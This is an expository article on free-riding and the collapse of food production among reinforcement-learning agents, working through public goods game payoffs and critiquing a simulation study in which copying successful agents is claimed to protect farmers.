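# Free-riding and the collapse of food production among learning agents that cannot keep what they produce

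## Producing food that others can take

In many computer simulations of cooperation, an agent can make food grow at some loss to itself, and nothing stops another agent from eating it. Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026) built a small world of this kind in *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents*. An agent can carry water to a crop plant and pull up the weeds that crowd it out. These actions carry a small penalty, and the watered plant becomes more nourishing as the summer goes on. A second agent that has carried no water can then eat it.

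A producer is an agent that gives something up to make food exist or grow. A free-rider, also called a cheater, defector or scrounger in the literature, eats what others produce without giving anything up to produce it. If free-riders do better than producers, and agents gradually shift to whichever behaviour does better, producers become scarce and the food disappears. This often happens in mixed groups, which contain both kinds of agent, but the food supply sometimes lasts in all-producer groups.

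David Hume described the free-rider problem in 1739–40. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, he wrote, but a thousand cannot, because each will look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists three conditions that tend to produce free-riding. What each member receives depends mainly on what the others contribute, each member gives up more by contributing than they get back from their own contribution, and one member's choice has little effect on what the others do.

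The encyclopedia also distinguishes free-riding proper, where some members contribute and others live off them, from non-production, where the incentive to hold back has stopped everyone from contributing. Nobody free-rides under non-production, because nobody produces anything to live off. A simulation that ends with no food and no producers may or may not have passed through a stage of free-riding, and the final state alone does not show which.

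### Production and restraint

A field can also end up empty because the agents ate too much, rather than because they did too little watering. Suppose that berries grow back only where some berries remain. Nobody needs to water anything, but everybody needs to show restraint and leave a few berries on the bush, even though a neighbour may then pick them.

Research on learning agents usually separates public goods dilemmas from commons dilemmas. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) describes the first as those in which an individual must give something up to provide a resource that everyone shares, and the second as those in which an individual gains by depleting a shared resource. The goods themselves also differ. A good is excludable if others can be kept from using it, and rival if one agent's use leaves less for the rest. *Investigating the Impact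 of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) gives a communal irrigation system as an example of a public good, which is neither excludable nor rival, and a fishery as an example of a common good, or common-pool resource, which is rival but not excludable.

Watering a crop resembles contributing to a public good, because the moist soil benefits whoever comes to harvest there. The ripe plant, however, feeds only the agent that eats it. Hamon and colleagues class their crop as a common-pool resource for this reason, and note that it needs active management against weeds as well as protection from over-harvesting. To find out why a crop failed, an observer has to count watering and weeding separately from harvesting. A drop in watering and weeding suggests that the agents did too little to produce food, while steady work combined with heavy harvesting suggests that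 they took too much.

Maintaining an existing shared good and creating a new one can have identical payoffs for a purely selfish player, but people treat the two problems differently. In *Reciprocity and the tragedies of maintaining and providing the commons* (2017), Gächter, Kölle and Quercia reported that low cooperation was more likely when people had to maintain a good than when they had to create one, under the same incentives. In *Preferences and Perceptions in Provision and Maintenance Public Goods* (2022), they again found more free-riders in the maintenance version. Results on over-harvesting may therefore not apply to production, even when the payoffs match.

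### The public goods game

The standard model of the production problem is the public goods game. Each member of a group decides whether to contribute. The total contribution is multiplied by r, the multiplication factor, and divided equally among all members, including those who gave nothing. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) states that this is a dilemma when r is greater than 1 and smaller than the number of members. The group as a whole gains from every contribution because r is greater than 1, but the contributor gets back less than they gave because r is smaller than the number of members.

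Suppose five agents split all their food equally, and each producer turns one unit of effort into three units of food (r = 3). If all five produce, they make 15 units, and each agent eats 3 and nets 2 after subtracting its effort. If one agent stops, the other four make 12 units and everybody eats 2.4. The agent that stopped nets the whole 2.4 because it spent no effort, while each producer nets 1.4. If nobody produces, everybody gets 0.

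| Producers in the group | Each producer nets | Each free-rider gets | Whole group nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | – | 10 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

An agent deciding whether to produce has to compare its payoff as a producer with what it would get by free-riding while the others stayed as they are, which is the free-rider's payoff one row further down. A producer in the full group gets 2.0 but would get 2.4 by stopping, and a lone producer would go from −0.4 to 0. The gain from stopping is always 0.4, because the agent no longer gives up 1 to produce and loses only 0.6, its fifth of the 3 units it would have made. However, each time an agent stops, the group's total payoff falls by 2. If all five agents reason this way, each ends up with 0 instead of the 2 it would get if they all produced.

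In a group of N agents, a producer gets back r/N for each unit it spends, so it gains by producing only if r/N is greater than 1. With r = 3, this holds in groups of at most two. In a pair, an agent's payoff falls from 2 to 1.5 if it stops while its partner continues. In a group of three, producing and stopping give the same payoff. In groups of four or more, an agent gains by stopping, and it gains more in larger groups because a producer's share of its own harvest is smaller.

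In a spatial world, N in this rule is the number of agents that share the food a producer grows, which may be smaller than the whole population. A plant in a remote corner may have two visitors even if fifty agents live on the map.

The r/N rule gives what an agent gains by changing its own behaviour, not which agent in a group earns more. This difference matters when agents are copied or selected rather than left to improve on their own. In every mixed group, a free-rider earns exactly 1 more than a producer because it does not give up the 1 that production requires. In a pair with one producer, for example, the producer nets 0.5 and the free-rider gets 1.5. The free-rider would get 2 if it also produced, but a procedure that copies the higher earner will still copy the free-rider.

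### Keeping the harvest

The dilemma depends on the food being open to all. Suppose instead that each producer can appropriate its output, meaning that it can keep others from taking it. Each producer then spends 1, eats 3 and nets 2 whatever the other four do, while an agent that produces nothing eats nothing. This removes the temptation to free-ride, even though the plants yield no more than before.

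Producing food can be worthwhile even if the producer controls only part of its harvest. Suppose it holds back some fraction and all five agents, including the producer, share the rest equally. The producer breaks even if it holds back one sixth, because it keeps 0.5 units outright and receives another 0.5 as its fifth of the remaining 2.5. It gains if it holds back more. This calculation assumes that guarding the food takes no effort, though in practice it usually does.

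### Where the game simplifies

The equal split is the game's least realistic feature when the good is food. A free-rider in the five-agent example can never take more than a fifth. In a simulated field it may take much more, because it can stand among the plants while the producers are away working. Hughes and colleagues studied a video-game-like task called Clean Up, in which apples grow faster when players clean a polluted river. The river lies apart from the orchard, so nobody can clean and eat at the same time, and players who clean lose mainly the apples that others pick in the meantime.

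They had groups of five people play Clean Up and sorted the players into cooperators and defectors by how much they cleaned. When all five cooperated, they collected about 372 apples each. A single defector among four cooperators collected about 466. When all five defected, they collected about 110 each. These results resemble the game above, but a single cooperator among four defectors collected about 150 apples, more than players did when everyone defected, whereas the lone producer in our example ends up with a net loss. Players in Clean Up were therefore tempted to defect when others worked, but there is no sign that they were better off idle when nobody else was working. Food production can thus have a free-rider problem even when holding back is not always the better choice, and we would then expect production to fall to a low level rather than to zero.

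The rule about r/N also does not predict what people do. *Translucent Players* (2016) summarises experiments in which contributions rise with the return a contributor gets on each unit, as the incentive would suggest, but also with the number of players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by contrast, cites experiments in which the social motives that restrain free-riding weaken as groups grow. The two findings may concern different comparisons, since adding players at a fixed r lowers the contributor's return, while adding them at a fixed return raises the total benefit. The incentive is a safer guide to the behaviour of simulated agents with no social motives, if one knows how they learn.

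### Agents that learn from reward

Most of the agents in these simulations are reinforcement learners, programs that act, receive a number called the reward, and adjust their behaviour to get more reward in future. In a farming world, the reward is typically positive when the agent eats and slightly negative when it does something laborious. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns what it observes into actions. The policy starts out more or less random. Over many thousands of rounds, training makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than usual and less likely if they led to less.

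Since watering comes before eating, the agent also needs a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, to weigh later rewards against present ones. A reward's value is multiplied by this factor once for each step of delay. In the world of Hamon and colleagues, a summer and a winter together last 40 steps. A meal 40 steps away counts for about 67 per cent of its value at a discount factor of 0.99, and about 1.5 per cent at 0.9.

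Agents may also produce nothing because they discount future food too heavily. Suppose an agent alone in a field must give up 1 unit of reward now to get 3 units of food in 40 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the future harvest is worth about 0.04 to the agent, so it will leave the field dry even though no one is there to steal from it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same harvest is worth about 2, which is enough to justify the work. It is therefore worth checking whether an agent on its own would have farmed before blaming free-riders for a barren field.

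Many studies use independent learners, which each adjust their own policy to raise their own reward and treat the other agents as part of their environment. Hughes and colleagues trained their agents this way, giving each a separate network and a separate stream of experience. The losses an agent causes others do not affect its learning unless the designers add something to the reward. In the five-agent game, an agent receives 0.6 for an effort of 1, so training pushes it, on average, towards producing less.

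### What it means for production to last

The statement that production lasts if everyone produces can mean several things, and only one of them concerns temptation.

A group of producers may have a fixed membership, with no agent able to change its behavior. Five agents programmed to produce will net 2 each for as long as the simulation runs. Hughes and colleagues describe an earlier study of Clean Up in which the experimenters took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small additional reward tied to the group, to compare groups with different numbers of cooperators. Such designs are useful for measuring how much better off a group of producers is, but they cannot show whether the producers would go on producing if they had the choice.

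It may also mean that all members run one shared policy, so no agent can learn to stop producing while the other four carry on. If each of the five produces with probability p, each expects to net 2p, so a procedure that tries out whole policies and keeps the best one will raise p to 1. But the result depends on how the training assigns credit. If it evaluates each agent's action by that agent's own reward, as many methods do, producing still brings a loss of 0.4, and the shared policy can change until all five agents produce little or nothing.

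Finally, it may mean that each member is free to stop producing and does not. This kind of stability is the one that bears on free-riding. With r = 3, an agent that stops loses 0.5 in a pair but gains 0.4 in a group of five, so only the pair is stable in this sense. If five independent learners keep producing, either something outside the bare game gives them a reason to, such as a way to guard the harvest or a reaction from the others that penalizes idleness, or they have not tried stopping often enough to learn that it pays more. A longer run would test the second explanation.

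## Reinforcement learners in the repeated public goods game

Suppose that N agents play the public goods game round after round, and that agent i produces in any given round with probability p_i. Producing costs 1. The agent's expected payoff per round is

U_i = (r/N)(p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N) − p_i

The sum in brackets is the expected number of producers, and every member eats r/N for each of them. To see which way learning pushes agent i, raise p_i a little and leave the other probabilities alone. The payoff then changes at the rate

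r/N − 1

This rate is the slope, or gradient, of the payoff with respect to p_i, and it does not depend on the other agents' probabilities. With r = 3 and N = 5, the slope is −0.4, which matches the loss in the earlier five-agent example.

A learner does not know this formula and learns only from its own rewards. If the other four agents each produce in nine rounds out of ten, they supply the learner with an average of 2.16 units a round. It then nets an average of 1.76 when it produces and 2.16 when it does not. If the others produce in only one round out of ten, it nets −0.16 when it produces and 0.24 when it does not. Not producing earns 0.4 more in both cases, so an agent that compares its rounds for long enough will learn to free-ride.

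Policy-gradient methods shift an agent's probabilities towards actions that brought more reward. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) describes how independent agents using these methods learn, on average, in the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The agents shift towards whichever of the two actions brings more reward.

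Five agents that all start as producers will therefore drift towards a zero probability of producing, though this can take a long time to show. A policy usually stores an unbounded number and converts it into a probability with an S-shaped function. With the standard logistic function, p changes at a speed proportional to the slope times [p(1 − p)]², so learning is about 640 times slower at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. An agent that almost always produces has very few idle rounds to compare with its productive ones. If p is exactly 1, it has no idle rounds and can't learn that idling earns more reward.

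### One policy for everybody

If all five agents instead run a single policy with one probability p, each agent's expected payoff is (r − 1)p, which has a slope of r − 1, or +2 in our example. Raising p still lowers each agent's payoff by 0.4 per unit of p through its own extra production, but the other four agents also produce more, which adds 4 × 0.6 = 2.4.

The learner follows this larger slope only if training counts the effect on everyone, for example by giving each agent the group's total payoff as its reward. Ordinary parameter sharing, which trains one neural network on all the agents' experience, does not count this effect. *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (2020) proves that parameter sharing amounts, on average, to picking one agent at random and improving its individual reward while the others keep the current policy, so the slope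 is again −0.4.

*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports failures of cooperation in a population whose agents all learned and acted through one shared network. The researchers also gave separate groups their own networks, to test whether sharing across the whole population caused the failures.

### Production without an incentive

Simulated learners sometimes keep producing when the slope is negative. *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas* (Mintz and Fu, 2024) combined learning with evolution in groups of five agents. The agents used Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the value of each action and adjusts the estimate towards the rewards it receives. They chose higher-valued actions more often, and a parameter called temperature set how random the choice was. They had no information about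 earlier rounds. In some runs, each agent also had a fixed chance of dying in every round and being replaced by the offspring of another agent, usually one with a high average payoff.

Mintz and Fu switched off replacement in one set of runs to study learning alone. For each contribution, the contributor gave up 1 and each of the five members received 0.9, which corresponds to r = 4.5 and a slope of −0.1. They set the temperature to 0.5, tried learning rates and discount factors between 0 and 1, and averaged 100 runs after 500 rounds. With a high learning rate and a low discount factor, the agents contributed about 85 per cent of the time, although holding back always gave a slightly higher payoff. When each member received 1.1 per contribution, which made contributing worthwhile, the agents contributed at a similar rate over a wider range of learning rates.

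The 85 per cent is far above what the average incentives would give. Mintz and Fu also derived an equation for the probability x of contributing when agents learn from average rewards and ignore the future:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[d − T ln(x/(1 − x))]

Here d is the payoff from contributing minus the payoff from holding back, and T is the temperature. The first term in the square brackets moves the agent towards the better action, and the second moves it towards choosing at random. With d = −0.1 and T = 0.5, the two terms cancel at x = 0.45.

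The gap probably arose because agents settled on a strategy too early. An agent's own choice changed its payoff by 0.1, while the choices of the other four could change it by 3.6. If all five contribute, an agent may record the resulting 3.5 as the value of contributing while its estimate for holding back is still 0. At a temperature of 0.5, it will then hold back about once in 1,100 rounds, and these runs lasted only 500. When everyone holds back, each agent earns 0, so none forms a similarly high estimate that would keep it holding back. Mintz and Fu warn that agents can settle on a strategy too early when rewards are large relative to the temperature.

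Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analysed this kind of false stability in a simpler game, where a player can give up c so that its partner gains b. Two Q-learners that start with sufficiently optimistic estimates can keep cooperating most of the time, even though defection has the higher payoff, if they explore in fewer than 1 − √(c/b) of rounds, or about 29 per cent when b is twice c. Above that rate, cooperation disappears. For the ordinary public goods game, Geng and colleagues find that everyone defecting is the only outcome in which each agent is doing the best it can against the others.

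In Mintz and Fu's other runs, the level of production was sensitive to the settings. Contributions first rose with temperature, then fell towards 50 per cent as the agents came to choose at random. Replacement increased contributions at some temperatures and made no difference at others. In a second, mathematical model, they let the temperature evolve, and selection favoured more exploration, less exploration or an intermediate amount, depending on how the reward grew with the number of contributors.

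### Producing on condition that others produce

The slope of −0.4 rests on the assumption that an agent's choice in one round has no effect on what the others do in the next. This may not hold if the agents can see how many of them produced in the last round. Suppose that when our agent produces, the probability that each of the other four produces in the next round rises by s. Producing lowers our agent's payoff by a net 0.4 in the current round. It adds 4s producers on average in the next round, each of which raises our agent's payoff by 0.6, and the agent multiplies this gain by its discount factor γ. Counting only the next round, the gain exceeds the loss if γs is greater than 1/6. With γ = 0.9, s has to be at least about 0.19.

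Agents without memory cannot respond in this way, because they produce with the same probability in all circumstances. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, derive the corresponding condition for two players. Each extra act of cooperation lowers a player's payoff by c and raises it by b times the partner's reciprocity, which is how much more likely the partner is to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Cooperating more therefore increases the player's payoff if that reciprocity exceeds c/b.

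Memory lets agents make their production depend on what others did before, but they still have to learn to do so. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) describes early experiments in which pairs of policy-gradient learners saw both players' last moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They cooperated reliably only when the payoffs made cooperation the better choice whatever the partner did, which meant the game was no longer a dilemma. Conditional cooperation and constant defection can both be stable, but learning often leads to constant defection from a wider range of starting points than it does to conditional cooperation.

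Barbosa, Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of Cooperation in N-Person Dilemmas through Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, had more success with groups of five. They set r to 2, so an agent lost 0.6 per round by producing. The simplest type of agent had no information about past rounds. A second type saw its own last action and what most of the others had done, a third saw the exact number of producers in the last round, and a fourth saw that number and its own last action. Each group learned for 20,000 rounds with a discount factor of 0.9. The researchers then took one agent from each of five separately trained groups, had them play 1,000 rounds together without further learning, and measured production over the last 100. They repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times.

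Their baseline agents saw the majority's last action and simply took the action with the higher estimated value, except for a random deviation in one round out of a thousand. They produced about 35 per cent of the time. The best result, over 80 per cent, came from agents that saw both the number of producers and their own last action, and that learned by an actor-critic method. In this method one part of the agent, the critic, estimates how good each action is in each situation, and another part, the actor, gradually adjusts the probability of producing in that situation. These are the average probabilities that the agents learned:

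| Producers in the last round | Chance of producing again, for an agent that produced | Chance of producing, for an agent that did not |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | – |
| 4 | over 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 0 | – | 0.58 |

The group settles at four producers and one free-rider. The producers net 0.6 each and the free-rider gets 1.6. A producer that stops gets 1.2 in that round instead of 0.6, but the three remaining producers then each continue with probability only 0.61, and production soon collapses. Once nobody is producing, each agent starts again with probability 0.58. If all five follow the average rule, there is roughly a one in four chance that exactly four will produce. Otherwise, they adjust for more rounds.

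The free-rider has little reason to start producing. Doing so would lower its payoff by a net 0.6, and it would also upset the arrangement, because with five producers the learned rule has each of them continue with a probability of only 0.60. Barbosa and colleagues' agents thus sustained high production in a mixed group, where the threat of collapse kept four members producing while the fifth lived off them. However, an agent that stops producing in response to a free-rider also hurts the other producers.

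More detailed observation was not enough to achieve this. With the baseline's simple rule for choosing actions, agents that saw the exact number of producers did worse than those that saw only what the majority had done. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), most studies of Q-learners in public goods games let agents see only their own past actions, so they cannot respond directly to a neighbour's idleness.

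Herings, Michaelides and Seel (2026), in *Algorithmic Learning in Local and Global Public Goods Games*, also found that Q-learners typically end up cooperating conditionally and moderately punishing those who fail to contribute. Almost none of their simulations reached a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing its behaviour after any history of play. When everyone benefited from everyone's contributions, a moderate share reached the weaker Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by switching strategy while the others keep theirs. In the remaining simulations, at least one agent had failed to learn a strategy that would have earned it more.

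### Exploration, learning rate and discounting

Less exploration led to more production in Barbosa and colleagues' simple learners. Among those that saw the majority's last action, production ranged from under 10 per cent to almost 80 per cent depending on how often they tried a random action. The high figures may reflect a failure to try anything else. At the lowest reported exploration rate, one round in 10,000, an agent makes about two exploratory moves during training, and these agents changed their strategy less than twice on average. The most productive actor-critic agents changed theirs about 25 times, so a lack of exploration is less likely to explain their production.

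Slow learning and a strong weight on future rewards also raised production in these experiments. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) similarly found that Q-learners with reputations cooperated only when the learning rate was small and the discount factor large. Mintz and Fu got high contributions under the opposite conditions, probably because their agents had no memory. When an agent cannot distinguish one situation from another, its estimate of future reward is the same whichever action it has just taken, so a higher discount factor does not help it learn how the others will react. A high learning rate lets a single high-reward round dominate the agent's estimates, which makes it more likely to settle early.

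Differences in learning rate between agents may matter as much as the average rate. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one another and used gradients to adjust their strategies. When every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended in unconditional defection. When the rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average, it ended in generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections in this game. Agents in both populations quickly stopped forgiving defections, but the slow learners in the mixed population still had much of their initial readiness to return cooperation, so others benefited from cooperating with them. The result may not apply to groups that share food, since each of these agents could respond to a defecting partner without harming anyone else.

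### Larger groups

As the r/N rule would suggest, production fell with group size for all the types of agent that Barbosa and colleagues compared. Large groups are also harder to learn in. Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, studied this effect while keeping the temptation to defect constant. They placed 2,500 agents on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with between 1 and 12 neighbours and saw how many of them had cooperated in the last round. Payoffs were averaged over neighbours, so defecting gained an agent 0.1 however many neighbours it had. Cooperation peaked at three neighbours and then declined. With one neighbour, agents hardly ever cooperated except by random exploration. With twelve, they kept switching between cooperating and defecting, and typically cooperated for only one round at a time. Ku and colleagues attribute this to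 the agents having more information than they could turn into a stable policy.

Network studies disagree about whether wider sharing reduces cooperation. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in the All-or-Nothing Public Goods game on Networks* (Meylahn, 2025) found lower contributions in denser networks. Herings and colleagues found more cooperation when payoffs depended on the whole population than when they depended only on neighbours, because agents coordinated on conditional strategies more easily. The games differ, so neither result settles whether wider sharing reduces cooperation in food production.

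Geng and colleagues studied a version of the game that is closer to farming, in which neglect makes the resource itself less productive. The multiplication factor is r_A in good times and r_B in bad times. In a group of k agents, good times turn bad with a probability equal to the share of members that hold back, and they return only after everyone has contributed. An agent that holds back while the others contribute saves 1 − r_A/k. It also causes, with probability 1/k, a bad round that costs it r_A − r_B. If γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1, contributing in both good and bad times is stable when

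k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)

Geng and colleagues simulated this game with r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2 and γ = 0.999, which puts the limit at about 4.4 agents. If the factor stayed at 2.8, agents would gain from contributing only in groups of two. The agents started out preferring to defect but learned to cooperate in groups of three, and cooperation was less common in larger groups. They could see whether the resource was in good or bad condition but not what the others had done, so they used its condition in place of a record of who had contributed.

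## Farming agents that copy successful policies

When Hamon and colleagues trained agents in groups of fixed size, farming emerged only in groups of about five or fewer. In a second experiment, they let the group grow by copying any agent that collected enough reward, and they removed any agent that collected too little. The population rose to 32 while the crop kept expanding. They conclude that social learning acts as a "firewall" against cheaters. This is puzzling because their procedure copies free-riders on the same terms as farmers, and free-riders earn more than farmers in a mixed group that splits its food equally.

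### The copying rule

A training run is a long series of episodes, each covering about 25 summers and winters. After an episode, the simulation adds up each agent's rewards. If an agent's total reaches an upper threshold and the population is below 32, the next episode includes a new agent that starts with a copy of the successful agent's policy. An agent whose total is at or below a lower threshold is left out of the next episode. All other agents continue as before. The population is limited to 32 to restrict the amount of computation, since each agent has its own neural network to train.

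Hamon and colleagues call this social learning, and cite archaeological evidence that early cultivation spread mainly through cultural transmission. However, each new agent in their model receives a complete policy at birth, and agents don't watch or imitate one another, so the process is closer to inheritance. They acknowledge that the procedure leaves out teaching. It also makes two changes at once, letting policies spread and letting the population grow.

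If the experiment had started with 20 beginners and they had learned to farm once copying was possible, copying would have overcome the size limit directly. However, the paper's main text gives the starting size only as a symbol, N₀. Hamon's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Towards open-ended dynamics in Artificial Life and Artificial Intelligence*, describes a preliminary version. It used the same training as earlier runs in which groups of four agents had learned to farm, and added copying and removal after a short warm-up. In that version the population apparently grew from four agents, few enough to learn farming without copying.

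The copies also keep learning. In Hamon's thesis, each copy is an independent agent that starts with its parent's parameters and is then trained separately. A copy can therefore learn to leave the watering to others without changing its parent's policy, whereas if both ran one shared policy, the parent would change too.

### Population and crop

In Hamon and colleagues' experiment, the population climbed to the limit of 32 under conditions that favoured farming, but stayed flat at 15 where farming did not emerge. The crop grew faster than a straight-line projection, even after the population stopped growing. Without copying, the crop grew ever more slowly and then levelled off. In the preliminary version, rewards dipped slightly when a new agent arrived but soon recovered, which led to more births. Hamon suggests the newcomers served as extra workers.

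These results show that a population of 32 can produce a large crop, but they are weaker evidence that copying keeps free-riders out. The population may have been lower where farming did not emerge, at 15 instead of 32, because foraging feeds fewer agents than farming, and free-riding may have had nothing to do with it. In the preliminary version, the example without farming was a world with plentiful wild food, where the population levelled off once it reached the number of foragers the wild plants could support.

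The comparison of crops has a similar weakness. Thirty-two agents have far more labour than a small group, so they may grow more food in total even if many of them do nothing. Total output also does not measure who did the work, since the groups studied by Barbosa and colleagues kept production high while supporting a free-rider. Counts of each agent's watering, planting and weeding in the group of 32 would be more informative.

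It is also hard to explain by copying why the crop kept growing after the population reached its limit. Once there are 32 agents, the rule makes no new copies until it removes an agent. An agent that learned to idle at this stage would keep its place as long as it ate enough to stay above the lower threshold. Food cannot carry over between episodes either, because each one starts with a fresh field. The later gains must therefore have come from the agents' own learning, or from removals that made room for new copies.

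### Which agents a threshold copies

In the five-agent public goods game, four producers net 1.4 each and the free-rider gets 2.4. If the copying rule has an upper threshold of 1.3, all five agents gain a copy, so the next episode has eight producers and two free-riders. If all ten share the food equally, their payoffs are the same as before, because four fifths of the population still produces. Another round of copying gives sixteen producers and four free-riders, so free-riders are still one fifth of the population.

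If the upper threshold is 1.5, only the free-rider gains a copy. The table shows the group from that point on, assuming a lower threshold of 0 and no further learning.

| Episode | Producers | Free-riders | Each producer nets | Each free-rider gets | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.4 | Copies the free-rider |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Copies both free-riders |
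| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Copies all four free-riders |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 1.0 | Removes the producers |
| 5 | 0 | 8 | – | 0 | Removes the free-riders |

Raising the threshold by 0.2 thus leads to extinction instead of steady growth. The lower threshold, 1.3, is not safe either, because payoffs change as agents learn. At that threshold, producers qualify for copying only while at least 77 per cent of the population produces, but free-riders qualify until that share falls below 43 per cent. If one of the original four producers stops working, the other three net 0.8 each and the two free-riders get 1.8 each, so the rule copies only free-riders. An agent also gains more by stopping as the group grows, from 0.4 with five agents to about 0.9 with 32 if they all share the food.

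A free-rider always earns 1 more than a producer in the same group. With any upper threshold for copying, therefore, either both kinds of agent are copied, only the free-riders are, or none are. With a lower threshold for removal, producers are removed first. Copying both kinds equally can at best leave the producers' share unchanged.

Producers do worse if copying depends on how much agents earn relative to each other. Suppose the group stays at five, and after each episode one of the lowest earners adopts the policy of the highest earner. The free-rider's policy replaces the producers' policies one at a time, however much the producers earn in absolute terms, and after four episodes nobody produces. This rule is arguably closer to what people usually mean by social learning, since existing members imitate whoever seems most successful. If social learning did protect the farmers in Hamon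 and colleagues' study, the protection may depend on an absolute threshold and room for the group to grow, and we should not expect it from imitation in general.

### Why free-riders might not spread

One possibility is that farmers leave more copies than free-riders, which would require them to earn more than idle agents in the same field. They could not do so if food were split equally, but they might in a simulated field, where a farmer working near the watered plants may be better placed to harvest them when they are most nourishing. Farmers could also do better if they mostly shared food with other farmers, a pattern known as assortment. But the agents all live on one grid around a single water source, and the copying rule does not keep free-riders away from the crops.

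Experimenters could test this explanation by training a free-rider and adding it to a group of farmers. They would disable its ability to water, plant or weed, and let it learn to live off four farmers whose policies stay fixed. After adding it to the group, they would switch off all learning, leave copying and removal on, and count each original agent's descendants. If the free-rider's descendants became a smaller share of the population, selection would be favouring farmers. A simpler control would keep the number and timing of births from a successful run but choose each parent at random. If farming lasted just as well, choosing successful parents would not have mattered.

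Another possibility is that there were hardly any free-riders to copy. Hamon found no strong free-riding in the four-agent groups that learned to farm, as every agent helped by watering, planting or removing competing plants. In most runs the agents shared nearly all the tasks. In one run, though, a single agent brought all the water while another did most of the planting, so counting only watering would have misclassified three agents as free-riders. If the population grows from one of these groups, every newcomer starts with a farmer's policy. The rule would copy a free-rider just as readily if one were present.

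Newcomers that inherit a policy also don't have to discover farming. In a large group of beginners, each agent has to learn that watering and weeding are worthwhile while the others act almost at random. A copy starts with a farming policy and joins agents that already farm. This could explain why a large population farms after copying but not when all its members start from scratch, even if free-riding played little part in the original failure.

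But it would not explain why the copies keep farming. They learn independently, and their training includes a bonus for varied behaviour, which gives them chances to discover that working less brings more reward. The obvious test is to start with 32 copies of one trained farmer, switch off copying and removal, and continue training for as long as in the original runs. If farming lasts, a good starting policy is enough, but if it slowly declines, inheritance only delays free-riding. A second version could use 32 farmers from eight separately trained groups of four. If they did as well as the 32 copies, the agents would need to be trained but would not need to be alike.

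Gradual population growth may matter too. When a newcomer joins a working farm, most of the others already know how to produce, and they have time to adjust before many more arrive. The small dips and quick recoveries in reward fit this explanation. The group may also learn to use more land as it grows. In one four-agent run, Hamon saw the agents spread out slightly as farming improved, perhaps because they were covering more land. If farmers work separate patches, fewer agents share each harvest, which weakens the incentive to free-ride.

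Experimenters could separate the effects of gradual growth and inherited policies by starting with four trained farmers and adding 28 untrained agents at the times when births occurred in a successful run. If the untrained agents learned to farm, gradual growth would be enough without inherited policies. A second test would add 28 copies of trained farmers all at once. If the copies failed when added together but succeeded when added gradually, the pace of growth would be essential.

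The published results fit inheritance and gradual growth better than they fit selection against free-riders. Inheritance and gradual growth don't require farmers to earn more than free-riders, and both allow the crop to keep improving after copying has largely stopped. But the experiment combines the two, so we can't tell how much each contributes. Calling social learning a firewall also implies that it would protect a farming group from free-riders already present, which a population descended entirely from farmers would not test.

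### Malthusian reinforcement learning

Hamon and colleagues cite an earlier method that also tied population to reward, from *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2019). It is named after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that higher incomes lead to population growth. The agents lived on separate islands and belonged to species. The members of a species shared one neural network, which learned from all their experience. If a species earned more reward on one island than its average elsewhere, more of its members went there in later episodes. The total population stayed fixed, so growth on one island meant decline on others, which Leibo and colleagues compare to migration.

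The changes in population were meant to help agents discover new behaviour. In one game, agents played young clams that could settle immediately for a modest reward or swim to distant food patches. Agents that trained alone always ended up settling immediately. Crowding pushed the agents on the islands outwards until some found the patches, and they later swam there even when playing alone. Agents trained in a fixed group of 32 also found the patches, but less consistently, and their performance eventually declined.

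A second game involved two types of shrub that suppressed each other's growth. Agents earned more if they kept eating one type, which also helped the other type grow. In one version, specialists in the rarer shrub could earn far more than specialists in the common one, although each kind of specialist benefited from the other's presence. Populations of four species earned more than populations of one, in total and per agent, because different species could specialise in different shrubs. The agents helped one another just by eating, so the game does not test free-riding on production that requires a sacrifice.

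The rule also limits free-riding in a way that the farming experiment does not. With four species and 960 agents, each species always had 240 members across all the islands. A free-riding species could gather food wherever others produced it, but it could never replace them in the population as a whole. In the farming experiment, a successful free-rider's descendants could fill every free place up to the limit of 32.

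## Groups with and without free-riders

In a single shared field, free-riders do better than producers, so copying the most successful agents spreads free-riding. If the population is divided into groups that each eat only their own food, free-riders still do better than the producers in their group. But groups with many producers grow faster, which can make producers more common in the population as a whole.

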